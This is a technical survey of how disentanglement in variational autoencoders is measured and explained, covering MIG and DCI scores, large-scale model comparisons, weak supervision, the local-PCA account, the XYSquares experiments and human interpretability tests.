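Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) together with β-TCVAE. For each factor, the gap is the difference between the information that the best and second-best entries carry about it, divided by the factor's total information. A factor with eight equally common values has 3 bits of information. If the best entry carries 2.1 bits about it and the second-best carries 0.6, the gap is (2.1 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.5. The MIG score is the average gap over all factors.

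The subtraction penalises rotated codes. If two entries each carried 1.3 bits about the factor, the gap would be zero, even if together they determined the factor completely.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018) defined in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The disentanglement score starts from the entries instead of the factors. One trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how important each entry is to each prediction. For a single entry, the importances are scaled to add up to 1, and the score is 1 minus their entropy, with logarithms to the base of the number of factors. An entry with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two factors has an entropy of

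−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

and therefore scores 0.53. An entry that is equally important to both factors scores 0. The overall score is an average in which each entry counts in proportion to its total importance. If the first entry accounts for 80% of the importance and the second for 20%, the code scores 0.42.

The same code can score high on one measure and low on the other. The β-VAE that split rotation on dSprites between two entries has high DCI disentanglement, because each of the two follows rotation alone. But both carry similar amounts of information about the angle, so the gap for rotation is close to zero. Using two entries is reasonable here because, as Eastwood and Williams note, a single entry with a bell-curve prior cannot accurately represent a factor that goes round in a circle.

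The DCI score also depends on the model that predicts the factors. In Eastwood and Williams's tests on rendered pictures of a teapot, a plain VAE scored 0.67 with linear predictors and 0.86 with random forests, which average many decision trees. A β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90, so the choice of predictor changed which of the two ranked higher.

### The test of 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starts per strength, on seven image sets, which makes 12,600 models. Four of the sets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB. The other three were new versions of dSprites: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with random noise in the background, and one with patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. Every model had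 the same network architecture and ten code entries. Repeating the experiments would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random start. The next table gives these figures for each image set, averaged over the six scores.

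| Image set | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| dSprites, coloured shapes | 33% | 64% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 19% | 32% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* background | 63% | 77% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 56% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |

Two data sets, SmallNORB and the *Scream* pictures, account for much of the 37%, and the average falls to 26% without them. The method may matter so much on the *Scream* pictures partly because AnnealedVAE did badly there.

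No method was consistently the best. On Cars3D, a lucky FactorVAE run at a poor strength often beat an unlucky one at a good strength. The comparison may have disadvantaged some methods, because Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of strengths in advance and used batches of 64 pictures throughout. Chen and colleagues had trained β-TCVAE on batches of 2,048, although they had found that small batches made little difference.

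All the scores except modularity tended to rank the models similarly, but the agreement was only mild outside dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covers more than 14,000 models, eight image sets and seven scores. It attributes the disagreements to different definitions of disentanglement and different ways of estimating how entries relate to factors.

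### Choosing a good model without labels

Large differences between runs would matter less if one could recognise the good runs. One can't use the scores for this on new data, because the true factors needed to compute them are unknown. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried several ways of choosing a model without using those factors.

In the 2019 study, no rule of thumb for choosing the penalty strength worked across methods and image sets. None of the tested quantities that can be computed without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the total correlation, reliably tracked the disentanglement scores.

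They also tested whether good settings carried over from one labelled image set to another. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting with the highest score for one random start and compared it with a randomly chosen model from another start. On the same image set and with the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different image set, and to 54.9% when the score was different too. Since ties counted as successes, the last figure is little better than chance. Settings did transfer well between dSprites and its coloured version, but even with a good setting, users still have to tell good runs from bad ones.

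### Correlated means and no clear gain in learning

Most of the methods succeeded in making the noisy codes uncorrelated, as their penalties were designed to do. However, researchers who use a trained VAE usually take the encoder's means, without the noise, as the code. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties made the noisy codes less correlated but the means more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it directly penalises correlation between the means.

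Noise can hide a correlation between the means of two entries. Suppose the means each have variance 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each entry. The noisy entries then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.09. If the means and the noise are normally distributed, the total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means but 0.004 nats for the noisy entries. A low penalty during training therefore does not guarantee that the means, which are the numbers a person reads, are independent.

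A common argument for disentangled codes is that other models can learn from them with fewer examples. To test it, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. However, a code that gives poor accuracy with any number of examples also gets a high ratio. On 3D Shapes, codes with higher MIG and DCI scores did give better results with 100 examples when the classifier was a set of decision trees. Trees split on one entry at a time, so they benefit more from having each factor in its own entry than linear classifiers, which can undo a rotation of the code.

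Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this negative result, because few of their models were well disentangled. They also did not test whether people found the codes easier to read. All seven image sets had a few independent factors with evenly distributed values, which makes them an easier case than photographs.

### Pairs of pictures

The theorem shifted researchers' attention to the extra information or assumptions a method needs. They look for conditions that give identifiability, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the entries. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) formally linked this property to the DCI scores.

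One option is to train on pairs of pictures that share some factors. For example, two pictures with factors (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5) differ only in the first factor. Their clean codes differ in one entry, but their mixed codes from the proof, (0.82, 0.82) and (0.57, 0.57), differ in both. Requiring the codes for each such pair to differ in only one entry therefore rules out the mixed code.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, examined which of three kinds of partial information guarantee disentanglement: labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by a given factor. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, then proved that pairs can be enough if one knows how many factors differ within each pair, even without knowing which ones. Their theorem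 assumes unlimited pairs, independent continuous factors and a smooth, invertible rule from factors to pictures. The set of shared factors must also vary enough from pair to pair that each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not even need the number of changed factors. The encoder processes both pictures, and the method uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions are for each entry. It treats an entry as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest values. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1 nats, the cut-off is 2.1 and the first two entries count as shared. The method averages the shared entries across the two pictures, so both reconstructions have to use the same values for them.

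Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five image sets, including camera images of a robot arm. Ada-GVAE consistently scored higher than the unsupervised models, and it remained competitive with the best of them when those were selected using labels. It usually worked best with β = 1, without the heavier penalty. The reconstruction loss on pairs also helped identify good models, probably because averaging an entry that should have changed spoils the reconstruction.

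The resulting codes also helped with other tasks. Models with a lower reconstruction loss on pairs made fairer predictions and were more accurate when the test pictures differed systematically from the training pictures, for example when every training object was red and no test object was. On visual puzzles made from 3D Shapes, they led to faster learning when examples were scarce. This is better evidence that disentangled codes are useful than the 2019 study found.

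However, the researchers made the pairs from image sets with known factors, changing some factors and keeping the rest. Consecutive video frames are a natural source of pairs, but many factors can change between frames, and Ada-GVAE worked better when fewer changed.

### Extra variables and restricted decoders

An auxiliary variable recorded with each observation, such as the time or a class label, can also restore identifiability. The factors must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must change with it.

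Suppose two factors follow bell curves, with variances 1 and 4 in the first half of a recording and 4 and 1 in the second. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two entries with a correlation of −0.6 in the first half and +0.6 in the second. The correlations cancel over the whole recording, so the entries look uncorrelated, but examining each half separately reveals the mixing.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. They trained a classifier to distinguish observations paired with their true auxiliary value from observations paired with a random one, and proved that this recovers the factors under suitable conditions.

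Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to VAEs. They first proved that a VAE is unidentifiable with any fixed prior, not just a bell curve. In their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), the prior depends on the auxiliary variable. If the prior for each of n entries has k adjustable parameters, the main theorem requires nk + 1 values of the variable at which these parameters differ enough. For example, two entries whose mean and variance both change require five values. Under some further conditions, the iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. One exception is when the factors follow bell curves and only their means change, because a rotation can then still go undetected.

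In a simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues mixed five signals with a neural network. The variances of the signals changed between 40 segments of 1,000 points each, and the segment number served as the auxiliary variable. Their method recovered signals that had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. The data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so the simulation shows that the method works when the right variable is available. Finding such a variable for a collection of photographs may be difficult.

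Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the result covered discrete observations, because they found an error in that proof after publication. The guarantees for auxiliary variables apply only as the amount of data grows without limit, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they do not specify how much data is enough.

A third approach is to limit the decoder. A linear decoder is enough if the factors do not follow bell curves, but it is too simple for most pictures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two factors can be recovered up to a rotation if the decoder is nonlinear but preserves angles. This removes the bending, but a rotation can still mix the factors and make the code hard to read. Few other such results appeared over the following two decades.

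### Agreement between runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find good models without labels or extra information. The method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that VAEs that disentangle the same data should learn nearly the same entries, apart from their order and sign, while VAEs that fail should each mix the factors differently. Models that agree with others are therefore more likely to be disentangled.

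To compute UDR, one trains several models with the same settings from different random starts and compares them in pairs. For each pair, one measures how strongly every entry of one model is related to every entry of the other, ignoring entries that carry almost no information. An entry's score is the square of its strongest relation divided by the sum of all its relations, so it is high when the entry has a single strong match. Strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64, while two equal strengths of 0.5 give 0.25. A pair's score is the average over its entries, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs.

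Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, mostly taken from the 2019 study. Its rankings correlated with those from four label-based scores at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The label-based scores correlated with one another at 0.67, so UDR did almost as well without labels. Five comparisons per model were enough for a useful ranking. UDR also predicted how fair a classifier trained on the code would be, with a correlation of 0.8.

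UDR has the advantage of not requiring a single correct list of factors. A colour, for example, can be described by its hue, saturation and brightness or by its amounts of red, green and blue. A label-based score accepts only the description used in its labels, whereas UDR accepts either if the models consistently learn it.

However, the theorem still holds, so if many runs agree, the reason must lie in how the training method interacts with the data. That interaction could also favour a code that mixes factors in the same way every time, and UDR would then rank it highly even though it hasn't separated the factors. Duan and colleagues also note that UDR can't detect a single good model among bad ones, and that it often gives higher scores to models that have found only some of the factors.

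*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies the same approach to language models instead of pictures. It trains autoencoders on the models' internal activity and chooses their settings by how closely runs from different random starts agree. Here too, good and bad runs are hard to tell apart without labels.

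## Why separate factors appeared on simple pictures, and when they do not

Locatello and colleagues proved that no unsupervised method can separate the factors in every data set, yet many VAEs did separate some of the factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes. Something in the training of VAEs, or in those pictures, must favour the clean code over remixed codes that fit equally well. Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups looked for the cause, and their findings also help explain why the same methods often fail on other data.

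The effect is weaker than the first results suggested. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, retrained the original β-VAE on dSprites with β = 4. Their median score on four of the five factors was 95%, compared with the 99.23% that Higgins and colleagues had reported. PCA scored 90%. Higgins and colleagues had left shape out of the score and discarded the worst half of their runs. Including shape lowered the new median to 77%. A convolutional network often scored almost 100% on four factors and around 90% on all five. But even in models with nearly perfect scores, traversals usually showed that only two of the five entries had learned a factor well.

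### How independent noise picks out axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, gave a theoretical basis for Burgess and colleagues' idea that independent noise determines the axes of the code. They call this an accident because they assume the VAE's designers chose independent noise mainly for computational convenience.

In a trained VAE, active code entries have little noise and carry information about the picture, while passive entries have collapsed. For an active entry, the σ² in the KL formula is negligible, so the penalty is about ½(μ² − 1) − ln σ. Rolínek and colleagues tested this approximation on dSprites with a ten-entry code and found that it stayed within 3% of the true penalty for the last 90.6% of training.

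Suppose a VAE has learned the clean code for the disc pictures, with position in one entry and size in the other. Near any picture, the decoder is roughly linear, so a small change in an entry changes the pixels in proportion. Moving the disc to the right brightens pixels on its right edge and darkens pixels on its left edge, whereas enlarging it brightens pixels on both edges. Each pattern of change is a list of 784 numbers. Multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel gives positive products on the right and equal negative products on the left. The products add up to zero, so the two lists are perpendicular.

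If the squared length of the list is 16 for position and 4 for size, noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ adds 16σ₁² + 4σ₂² to the squared error, on average. Less noise would lower this error but raise the KL penalty, which contains the term −ln(σ₁σ₂). For a given penalty, the product σ₁σ₂ is therefore fixed, say at 0.01. The error is then smallest when both entries contribute equally, which happens at σ₁ ≈ 0.07 and σ₂ ≈ 0.14, where the total added error is 0.16.

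Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each entry change position and size together, and both lists then have a squared length of (16 + 4) / 2 = 10. The best choice is σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.1, which gives an error of 0.20. The KL penalty is the same as before, because a rotation also preserves the sum of the squared means. The error is 25% higher, so training favours the clean code. If the noise could be correlated across entries, it could rotate with the code and the error would stay at 0.16.

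Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version of this for nonlinear decoders by treating them as linear near each picture. Among all local rotations of the code, those with the lowest noise error make the decoder's directions perpendicular. With two entries, a rotation does not change the area of the parallelogram that the decoder's two directions span, and for a given area the product of the side lengths is smallest when the parallelogram is a rectangle. Each entry then follows a local principal direction, which PCA would find among small changes around that picture. The factors end up in separate entries if they happen to lie along those directions.

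The argument does not explain why a model would separate two factors with equal squared lengths. If position and size both had a squared length of 10, the error would be 0.20 before and after the rotation. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to such a tie, so the β-VAE's use of those two axes remains unexplained. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE favor these axes because they put an extra penalty on total correlation, which rises when an evenly filled square of positions is rotated. In a β-VAE, the rotation leaves the total penalty unchanged, because it also brings each entry's distribution closer to a bell curve, which lowers the penalty by exactly as much as the higher total correlation raises it.

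Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the supposed cause. They trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across entries and compared it with other models on dSprites. The disentanglement score in the table is a variant of MIG, and the last column shows how far the decoder's directions are from perpendicular.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from perpendicular |
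|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Plain VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more nearly perpendicular directions tended to have higher disentanglement scores. The tendency toward perpendicular directions was weaker on handwritten digits, where the VAE's distance from perpendicular was 1.59 and the plain autoencoder's was 1.83.

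### Breaking the effect with faint patterns

If VAEs follow local principal directions, then changing those directions should spoil the separation of factors, even when the factors themselves stay the same. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, using changes that barely alter the pictures.

They first trained several β-VAEs on the same pictures and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG scores. Because such runs differed so much, they suspected that a clean and a mixed code were competing solutions. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each picture so that the mixed code would reconstruct the pictures better and the clean code worse. The pattern depended only on the picture's factors and changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 (black) to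 1 (white). As a control, they added random noise within the same limits.

The next table gives the average MIG scores on 3D Shapes over ten random starts. SlowVAE is a VAE for sequences that assumes few factors change from one picture to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also uses sequences, but it trains a classifier instead of rebuilding the pictures.

| Method | Original pictures | Designed pattern | Random noise |
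|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The designed pattern cut the scores of all four VAE methods by more than half, while the random noise did not lower them. PCL was unaffected. The β-VAE's score fell close to a plain autoencoder's 0.06. SlowVAE's drop is the most surprising because its assumptions about sequences are supposed to make the factors identifiable, yet it still depended on the local structure of the pictures.

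The results on dSprites are less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell more with the noise (from 0.27 to 0.16) than with the pattern (to 0.20). Zietlow and colleagues explain that noise hides factors such as rotation, which change few pixels in these pictures.

A much heavier penalty recovered some of the lost score, but only once the models had fewer active entries than factors, so they could no longer represent every factor.

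These patterns are a worst case, since building them required knowing the true factors and having a failed run to imitate. They show how little it takes to undo disentanglement in a VAE, but not how often natural pictures have an unhelpful local structure, which Zietlow and colleagues leave open.

### A nonlinear version of the argument

Both papers treat the decoder as linear near each picture. In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024) object that real decoders are too nonlinear for this. They describe the decoder near a picture as a matrix followed by a nonlinear function, and prove that the noise error is lowest when the columns of the matrix are perpendicular. The resulting pixel changes need not be perpendicular, because the nonlinear function is applied after the matrix.

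They also try to prove that perpendicular columns promote disentanglement, which earlier work had supported only with experiments. For a given noise error, perpendicular columns allow a lower KL penalty, and a lower penalty brings the codes of similar pictures closer together. Changing one entry of the code should then move the picture along a single principal direction of the data. Each entry controls one factor only if these directions match the factors, which was also the main condition in the old account.

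To test the approximation, Bhowal and colleagues fitted a linear and a nonlinear function to the decoder's behaviour around each picture, using three kinds of VAE on four image sets. The nonlinear function had the lower error in 11 of the 12 combinations, such as the β-VAE on 3D Shapes (0.794 against 0.824 for the linear function). The exception was the β-VAE on MPI3D, where the nonlinear function did much worse (0.804 against 0.524). A more flexible function usually fits better anyway, so these results are weak evidence about the theory.

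Bhowal and colleagues found that models with more nearly perpendicular columns had higher disentanglement scores, although they compared only three kinds of model on each image set. They also concluded that the exact alignment of the code remains an open question.

### Pixel differences that track the factors

Perpendicular directions help to explain which axes a code uses, but not which pictures become neighbours in the code. In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, Michlo, Klein and James (2022) argue that the neighbours depend on a lucky feature of the standard image sets.

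A VAE's noise favours codes that place similar pictures close together. Michlo and colleagues measure similarity by the reconstruction loss between two pictures, which they call perceived distance. With squared error, this distance is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixels.

In most of the standard datasets, the perceived distance between two pictures grows with the difference in their factors. For example, two discs share a larger fraction of their white pixels the closer they are in size, so comparing pixels is enough to put pictures that differ only in size in the right order. Michlo and colleagues found the same pattern of distances between the original pictures, between their codes and between their reconstructions in a β-VAE trained on Cars3D.

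In *Data Overlap*, an extended version of the paper, Michlo, James and Klein (2022) also measured how much each factor changes the pixels. For each factor, they sampled 50,000 pairs of pictures, with all the other factors equal within a pair.

| Image set | Average squared difference when one factor changes | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | vertical position 0.058, horizontal position 0.056, size 0.025, shape 0.021, rotation 0.017 | 0.075 |
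| 3D Shapes | wall colour 0.112, floor colour 0.109, object colour 0.042, shape 0.021, size 0.018, viewing angle 0.012 | 0.243 |
| Cars3D | viewing direction 0.036, car model 0.035, camera height 0.017 | 0.052 |
| SmallNORB | lighting 0.053, toy category 0.011, viewing direction 0.009, toy within the category 0.007, camera height 0.003 | 0.054 |

In dSprites, changing the horizontal position alters about 230 of the 4,096 pixels on average, and a rotation alters about 70. As the capacity of Burgess and colleagues' network rose, it began to encode the factors in order from most pixels changed to fewest. Pixel counts alone therefore predict which factors a tight bottleneck will drop.

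In SmallNORB, two pictures of the same toy under different lighting differ almost as much as two random pictures, while changing the toy's category has about a fifth of that effect. A VAE with little capacity would therefore be expected to record lighting before category, which is the wrong order for sorting the toys by kind.

Similar effect sizes may also partly explain a failure that Kim and Mnih reported. Many of their runs on 3D Shapes did not separate shape from size, two factors that have similar effects on the pixels (0.021 and 0.018). According to the noise argument, when effects are this similar, training only weakly favours axes that separate the factors. But the effects of wall colour and floor colour are just as close to each other, and the same runs separated those factors more successfully, so effect size cannot be the whole explanation.

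Michlo and colleagues also note that pictures differing in one factor are usually closer together than random pairs. They take this as further evidence that the factors are natural axes of the data. The evidence is weak because random pairs usually differ in several factors and would be further apart in almost any image set.

### Pictures with constant pixel distance

To test their explanation, Michlo and colleagues made an image set in which pixel differences contain no information about the order of factor values. They compare it to a chess piece that can stand only in the middle of a square. After a move, the piece covers none of the pixels it covered before, whether it went to the next square or across the board.

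The XYSquares set contains pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue square of 8 by 8 pixels. Each square can take eight horizontal and eight vertical positions that do not overlap, which gives six factors with eight values each, or 262,144 pictures. Each picture has 12,288 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Moving one square changes 64 of these numbers from 1 to 0 and another 64 from 0 to 1, so the average squared difference is 128 / 12,288, or 0.0104, however far and in whichever direction the square moves. Squared error therefore doesn't show which of a square's 64 positions share a row or column, and shuffling the positions would leave all the distances the same.

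A person would still immediately name the factors in XYSquares as the horizontal and vertical positions of three coloured squares, but the VAEs did not find them. Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, the method that learns from pairs of pictures, with eight penalty weights and codes of 9 and 25 entries. The best runs on XYSquares scored far below the best runs on the four standard sets on both MIG and DCI disentanglement. In the traversals, changing one entry had no obvious effect that matched a factor.

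The theorem about pairs assumes continuous factors and a smooth rule from factors to pictures, but positions in XYSquares change in jumps, so Ada-GVAE's failure there does not contradict the theorem. The failure does show that knowing two pictures share some factors may not help much in practice when the pixels give no clue to how the values are ordered.

Two further experiments restored the missing clue. In the first, Michlo and colleagues kept eight positions along each axis but reduced the spacing between them from eight pixels to one. This made neighbouring positions overlap, and the scores rose as the overlap increased. With a spacing of seven pixels, only immediate neighbours overlapped, which was often too little to help.

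The other experiment left the pictures alone and changed the reconstruction loss by adding a second squared error, computed after blurring both the input and the reconstruction. The blur averaged over a window of 63 by 63 pixels, wide enough that even squares on opposite sides of a picture overlapped. Squares that were closer together now had a smaller perceived distance, and both methods scored much higher on the original XYSquares.

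The blur works because the researchers already knew that position mattered. Michlo and colleagues accept this and conclude that a person must adjust the loss to suit the desired factors for a VAE to learn them. Human knowledge about the concepts then enters through the choice of loss instead of through labels.

Their further claim that disentanglement comes from the data and the reconstruction loss, rather than from the KL penalty or any special algorithm, is too strong. Rotating a whole code does not change the distances between its points, so perceived distance alone cannot explain why the factors lie along separate entries. Rolínek and colleagues' β-VAE with correlated noise had the same data and reconstruction loss as the standard one, but its score was only about a third as high. Disentanglement seems to require both pixel differences that reflect the factors and noise that is independent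 from entry to entry.

### Photographs of a robot arm

Photographs have shadows, reflections and sensor noise, which can obscure the pixel differences that matter. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D to study the step from rendered pictures to photographs. The dataset has three versions: camera images of a robot arm with an object, realistic renderings of the same scenes, and simpler renderings. Each version has 1,036,800 images and seven factors, according to *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020). The factors are the object's colour (6 values), shape (6) and size (2), the camera height (3), the background colour (3) and two rotations of the arm (40 each).

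*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports results for β-TCVAE on Kim and Mnih's score, where guessing among seven factors would give about 0.14. The paper also tests DEAR, the weakly supervised method it introduces.

| Training images | Test images | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.58 | 0.96 |
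| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.34 | 0.56 |

β-TCVAE did equally well on photographs and on renderings, so the camera was not what held it back. With both, it scored well below the 0.82 that FactorVAE had averaged on dSprites, although the two figures come from different models and studies. A code learned on one version worked poorly on the other, even though the scenes had the same factors, and supervision did not prevent this drop.

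A heavier KL penalty, the usual remedy, did not help on these scenes either. Fil and colleagues trained β-VAEs on the simpler renderings with β, the penalty's weight, set between 0.1 and 10. β = 0.1 scored best, followed by β = 1, whereas values above 1 had done best on dSprites. Fil and colleagues suggest that the right weight depends on how hard the pictures are to rebuild. A heavy penalty may also have removed factors that change few pixels, as it can with rotation in dSprites. In the 2026 tests by Vu and colleagues, scores at high β also fell most steeply on the photographs.

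The factors in MPI3D are independent even in the photographs, because the arm worked through every combination of factor values. This still makes MPI3D more convenient than most collections of photographs, where the factors are not independent.

### Factors that change together

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues (2020) ran a large study in which they introduced correlations between pairs of factors in the training data. Bhowal and colleagues conclude from this work that two correlated factors are hard to identify and separate because they can change together in the data.

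The usual penalties make this worse, as the disc pictures show. Suppose discs further to the right tend to be larger. Position and size both follow bell curves with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Ignoring the noise, the clean code has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. The sum and difference of position and size are uncorrelated, so a code that uses them instead has a total correlation of zero. If each entry is scaled to variance 1, this mixed code also matches the prior of a standard VAE exactly, whereas the clean code diverges from it by 0.51 nats. The KL penalty, the total-correlation penalty and DIP-VAE's covariance penalty therefore all favour a code that mixes the factors.

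Correlation between the factors also changes the principal directions. With a linear decoder and the earlier squared lengths of 16 for position and 4 for size, the direction of greatest pixel variance is position alone when the factors are independent. When their correlation is 0.8, that direction combines position and size, and a traversal along it shows a disc whose size increases by 0.20 for every 0.23 it moves to the right.

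## Testing whether people can read a code, 2021

Earlier evidence that some codes are easier to read than others came from disentanglement scores and from traversals that the researchers inspected themselves. Neither shows that another person could work out what each entry does. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving people codes to adjust and measuring how well they did.

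### What scores and traversals miss

Scores such as MIG and DCI compare the codes of test pictures with the true factors. They do not use the decoder, although a person reading a code sees only what the decoder produces. In *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) trained VAEs on two-bar melodies, using labels to tie certain entries to musical properties such as rhythm and scale. All three of their training methods beat a β-VAE on MIG and two other scores, and rebuilt the melodies with over 90% accuracy. But in one model, changing the entry for scale did not change the scale. When Pati and Lerch decoded 10,000 random codes from that model, on average only 24% of the melodies had a valid value for a given property. The best of the three methods reached 54%.

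*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that the existing scores also do not reliably rate disentangled codes high and entangled codes low. For example, Fil and colleagues' models had nearly perfect scores but only about two well-learned entries.

Traversals show the decoder's output, but Kim and Mnih considered them too subjective for comparing methods. A fair comparison would require looking at many traversals, from different starting images, random seeds and stages of training.

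A single row can also mislead when entries interact. Ross and colleagues made a data set called Sinelines, in which each example is a curve of 64 points, a straight line plus a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. If the amplitude is 2, changing the frequency can move a point by up to 4. If the amplitude is 0.05, no point can move by more than 0.1, and a traversal of the frequency looks like a row of identical lines. Someone who saw only that row would think the frequency entry had collapsed, even though the code is perfectly disentangled.

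### The interactive reconstruction task

Ross and colleagues let participants change all the entries themselves. Each question works as follows:

1. The program picks two codes from held-out data and decodes both. One output is the starting picture and the other is the target.
2. The participant sees both pictures, a percentage for how well they agree, and one slider per code entry. An entry with a few separate values has buttons instead. The controls have no names.
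3. When the participant moves a slider, the decoder redraws the picture at once.
4. The question ends when the agreement reaches a threshold. Participants who are still trying after 30 seconds, or 45 for handwritten digits, may skip to the next one.

The target is an output of the decoder, so an exact match exists even if the model reconstructs real images badly. On dSprites, the threshold was 90% agreement. For two white squares 20 pixels wide at the same height, this means their horizontal positions can differ by at most two pixels. On Sinelines, 90% of the points had to be within 0.5 of the target.

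The program recorded the slider positions and the remaining error up to ten times a second. From these records, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of questions solved, the time taken, how far the sliders moved and the squared error accumulated over the attempt. Participants also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

Participants who know what the entries do can pick the right sliders, move them in the right direction and set each one about once. Without that knowledge, they can still nudge sliders and watch the percentage, but they should take longer and fail more often.

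For comparison, other participants did a single-dimension task, which resembles earlier tests of classifiers. They saw one decoded example and guessed whether a hidden entry was low, medium or high, with the help of either traversals or groups of examples with low, medium and high values. Ross and colleagues deliberately gave this task the weaknesses they wanted to avoid, such as showing entries separately and giving feedback only after each answer, so it is a weak baseline.

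### Sprites and curves

The first large study had 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 15 for each combination of data set and task version. Each participant worked with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose code entries were the true factors. All three models had five code entries. The table gives the averages for interactive reconstruction.

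| Data and model | Solved | Seconds per question | Difficulty | Accumulated error (thousands) | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 15% | 81 | 6.9 | 56 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| dSprites, VAE | 51% | 97 | 6.2 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 75% | 49 | 4.2 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 34% | 99 | 5.9 | 164 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 63% | 53 | 4.1 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
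| Sinelines, ground truth | 83% | 70 | 4.0 | 52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

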